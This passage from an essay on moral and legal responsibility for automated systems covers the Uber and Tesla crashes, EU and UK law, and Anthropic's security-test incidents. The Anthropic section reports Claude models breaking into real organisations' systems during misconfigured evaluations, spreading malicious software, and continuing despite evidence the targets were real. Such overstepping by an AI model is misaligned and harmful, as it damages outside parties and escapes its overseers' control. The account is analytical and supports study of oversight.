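The car, a Volvo, also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to make the two systems compatible, so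 these problems could have been fixed beforehand.

That left Vasquez, whose brakes and steering worked. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond. Its stricter calculation starts when the car came out of a bend, 74 metres from the point of impact, and leaves the operator 1.9 seconds to start braking. That figure seems slightly too low. At 20 metres per second, with the braking force that police calculated for that road, the car needed about 22 metres to stop, and the remaining 52 metres would have taken 2.6 seconds. That is close to the 2.7-second average in the takeover experiments, but Uber told its operators to keep a foot over the brake pedal. Braking slightly too late would also still have reduced the speed.

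Vasquez did not know that Herzberg was there, but her ignorance was probably culpable. Her training had covered jaywalkers and Uber's ban on phones, and she had completed the route 73 times. Yet she spent about a third of the driving time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. Records showed that her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers said the programme was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at work messages on another phone. If so, Uber may share the blame for the distraction, but she still looked away from the road when her job was to watch it.

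Uber's managers had much longer to see the danger. The company trained operators with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers, but its software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road except at a crosswalk. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phone use, yet it seldom checked recordings from its in-car cameras. In autumn 2017, it removed the second operator from each car, which allowed it to test more cars.

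The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. The NTSB states that it does not assign blame, but this ranking of causes can easily suggest it. The but-for test does not support the ranking, because if Volvo's simulation is right, working emergency braking would probably have saved Herzberg even with Vasquez looking down.

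The criminal case focused on the operator, Vasquez. In a one-page letter, the Arizona prosecutor Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but did not explain why. Polk recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen", which is a question about the epistemic condition. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber had made such a crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona (Fortune, 2019).

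Vasquez had real control and stopped using it, so she was not simply a moral crumple zone. But the managers who removed her colleague from the car and rarely checked the cameras also deserved blame, and no criminal court examined their decisions.

### The Florida verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee's Tesla Model S ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, at 62 mph and hit a parked car. The impact pushed that car into two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's combination of adaptive cruise control and automatic steering, which requires the driver to watch the road.

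The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts both sides agreed on before the trial. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked car, but it did not sound a warning or brake. Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before the crash and showed only a visual alert, which did not help because the driver was looking at the floor.

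McGee had also overridden a safeguard, Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road, by pressing the accelerator. A message 66 seconds before the crash warned that the cruise control would not brake. The two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled the separate emergency braking.

McGee had enough control to prevent the crash. He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance the car would cover in 11 seconds at 62 mph. He knew that he had to watch the road and that the car would not stop for stop signs, but he testified that he expected it to stop for a parked car. That belief makes his mistake easier to understand, but it doesn't excuse him for taking his eyes off the road when he knew a stop sign could be ahead.

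Tesla had evidence that this driver, McGee, was inattentive. In three months, its system had recorded 23 "strikeouts" against him for failing to pay attention. He often got round them by pulling over, putting the car in park and then back in drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash, he already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla's manual said that the steering feature was for highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let him use it on a two-lane rural road.

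Tesla had also received a general warning. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and detect inattention better. Tesla did not respond. Years after McGee's crash, NHTSA published its finding that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. That finding is evidence about the design, but it cannot show what Tesla knew in 2019.

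It was harder to prove that Tesla's omissions caused the crash. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign. But one expert thought the stricter limits Tesla introduced in a later recall would probably have suspended McGee from using Autopilot that day.

Judge Beth Bloom left the main questions to a jury. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that one was whether Autopilot was defective because drivers could activate it on roads it was not designed for. Bloom also let the claim of inadequate warnings proceed, partly because drivers might find it hard to locate the risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen, according to Stempel (2025). She dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation.

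In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that Tesla had to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee was not a defendant and had settled separately with the victims. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

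The 33% determined Tesla's share of the compensation, but it is a poor measure of how much the jury blamed the company. Punitive damages are meant to punish, and Florida law generally reserves them for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The jury could therefore think that McGee contributed more to the crash and still condemn Tesla's conduct severely.

In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal is before the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla, arguing that the law should not require carmakers to adopt non-standard features and that the punitive award is excessive. A reversal on either ground would not show that Tesla's managers acted well, because the appeal court would be deciding what the law requires.

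### Anthropic's misconfigured security tests

The third event involved no driver, and the supposed safeguard was a barrier meant to contain a test. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. In a later assessment, the company added a fourth incident and revised its explanation.

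Another company had built the exercises, in which a model had to find information hidden on a fictional target's computer. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access. Anthropic had intended this, but a misconfiguration left a connection open. As is standard in such tests, the models were also running without the filters that normally block cyberattacks, which made isolation more important than usual.

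People could presumably have stopped the tests, but they did not know they needed to. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. Anthropic found the first three incidents afterwards by searching about 141,000 records. The fourth occurred in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

The models' written reasoning differed from case to case:

- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. It uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.
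- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped when it later recognised the mistake, but in most reruns it continued.
- Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to have mistaken real targets for simulated ones. It now considers the behaviour misaligned, meaning that the models acted in ways it did not want. It says the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and pursued their tasks recklessly. It also says it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote.

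Researchers could test those beliefs by experiment, which no court can do with a driver's. They edited the evidence shown to Mythos 5 and reran it from points in the original record. Making it clearer that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Its false assumption that it had permission therefore seems to have affected its behaviour, whereas Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation explains much less.

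This affects what people should have foreseen, but it does not establish that Mythos 5 is morally to blame, which would require that it can be answerable for its actions. Anthropic had reported milder versions of both problems in earlier models, though it had found nothing this severe in its tests before release. A developer that knows a model may behave recklessly has a strong reason to check the barrier around it, especially after switching off other safeguards. The company that built the exercises shares that responsibility, though how much depends on who configured the connection and who was supposed to check it.

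The misconfiguration cannot explain every such incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took unauthorised actions online.

So far, Anthropic itself has done the most to account for what happened. It notified the affected organisations, published its findings and set new requirements for outside testers. It has also given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to its records and staff for an independent investigation. Independence matters here because Anthropic has an interest in how people divide the blame between its models, its staff and its partner.

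### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Laws can assign duties before anything goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act does this for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, education and medicine. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect when it is malfunctioning
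- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

The first three items concern knowledge and the last two concern control. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

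Together, the two articles cover much of what Sterz and colleagues require for effective oversight, but neither sets a maximum workload or a minimum time for each decision. A hospital could give a doctor an override, a training course and 200 recommendations to check in an hour, and still claim to have complied. A regulator could convincingly reply that the doctor lacks the necessary support and that the oversight is not effective, but that reply depends on how regulators and courts interpret fairly general words. Requiring awareness of automation bias may also achieve little, since ChatGPT's errors misled even doctors with training in AI literacy.

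The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces. Two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation guards against the problem of the copying radiologist.

The EU's Digital Omnibus amendments postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Cars mostly come under separate vehicle-safety laws, so Article 14 would not directly govern a case like McGee's.

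### The manufacturer's control after a sale

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers compensation for harm, treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if it is likely enough and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

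Makers could traditionally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they had sold the product. The directive limits this defence for products that remain within the "manufacturer's control". A maker keeps control if it can supply software updates, or if it authorises someone else to supply or modify a component. It can then be liable for a defective update, or for failing to provide an update needed for safety. A court must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.

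Under the directive, the sedation system was within its maker's control if the maker could update the software, even though the maker lacked an operator's control and could not have stopped the fatal dose that night. In that case, the maker would probably have to pay if a court found the system defective.

The directive also treats knowledge differently. A maker can escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product was not enough for anyone to discover the defect, although member states can restrict this defence. The defence does not depend on what the maker's own engineers knew, so a small company that missed a published warning could be liable even if its engineers were only slightly to blame.

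Under the directive, a victim in a case like McGee's could also recover more from the maker, because the maker's liability to the victim does not fall when another person, such as a driver, helped to cause the harm. The maker can try to recover part of the money from that person. In Florida, the jury divided responsibility, so Tesla had to pay only its own share of the compensation.

### The user-in-charge in British law

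Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines a "user-in-charge" as a person in a position to control an authorised self-driving car while it drives itself. This person is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light, but still has other duties, such as making sure the car is insured.

The immunity does not cover someone who has to monitor the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately, because the Act does not count such a car as driving autonomously. Vasquez and McGee both had to watch the road, so neither would have qualified.

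A self-driving car can ask the user-in-charge to take over, but it must give them enough time to prepare. Their immunity normally ends when that time runs out, whether or not they have responded. The car must also be able to deal safely with a user who does not take over. This is a sensible precaution, given how slowly some drivers took over in the simulator experiments.

Responsibility for how the car drives passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the maker or software developer. Regulators can fine this company or withdraw its authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information can also be a crime, with heavier penalties if it leads to a death. The Act also restricts marketing that could make people think a car drives itself when it does not, a concern similar to the complaint about the name "Autopilot". The government plans to have the full system in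 place in the second half of 2027.

### Where legal fault and moral blame part

Criminal courts need proof beyond reasonable doubt that a particular defendant committed a defined offence. Prosecutors could build such a case against Vasquez relatively easily because a camera had recorded her looking down. Removing the second operator was a business decision that endangered people only in combination with other decisions, such as disabling the Volvo's braking. People can be seriously to blame for such decisions even when no prosecutor can match those decisions to an offence.

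Product liability can do the opposite and make a company pay even though nobody there did anything wrong. This can be fair, because the maker profits from the product and can spread the cost over all its customers, while the victim may have no other way to recover the loss. As with the pet owner, paying is not evidence of blame. A settlement is not evidence of blame either, because a company may settle to avoid the cost or publicity of a trial.

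A person with legal immunity can still be morally to blame. Suppose a user-in-charge looks up from a book and sees a child in the road. The car isn't slowing down, and the user has four seconds to brake but doesn't, because they decide that braking is the company's job. The Act may protect the user from prosecution for the way the car drove, but they are to blame for the child's death because they knew the danger and had a working brake and enough time to use it.
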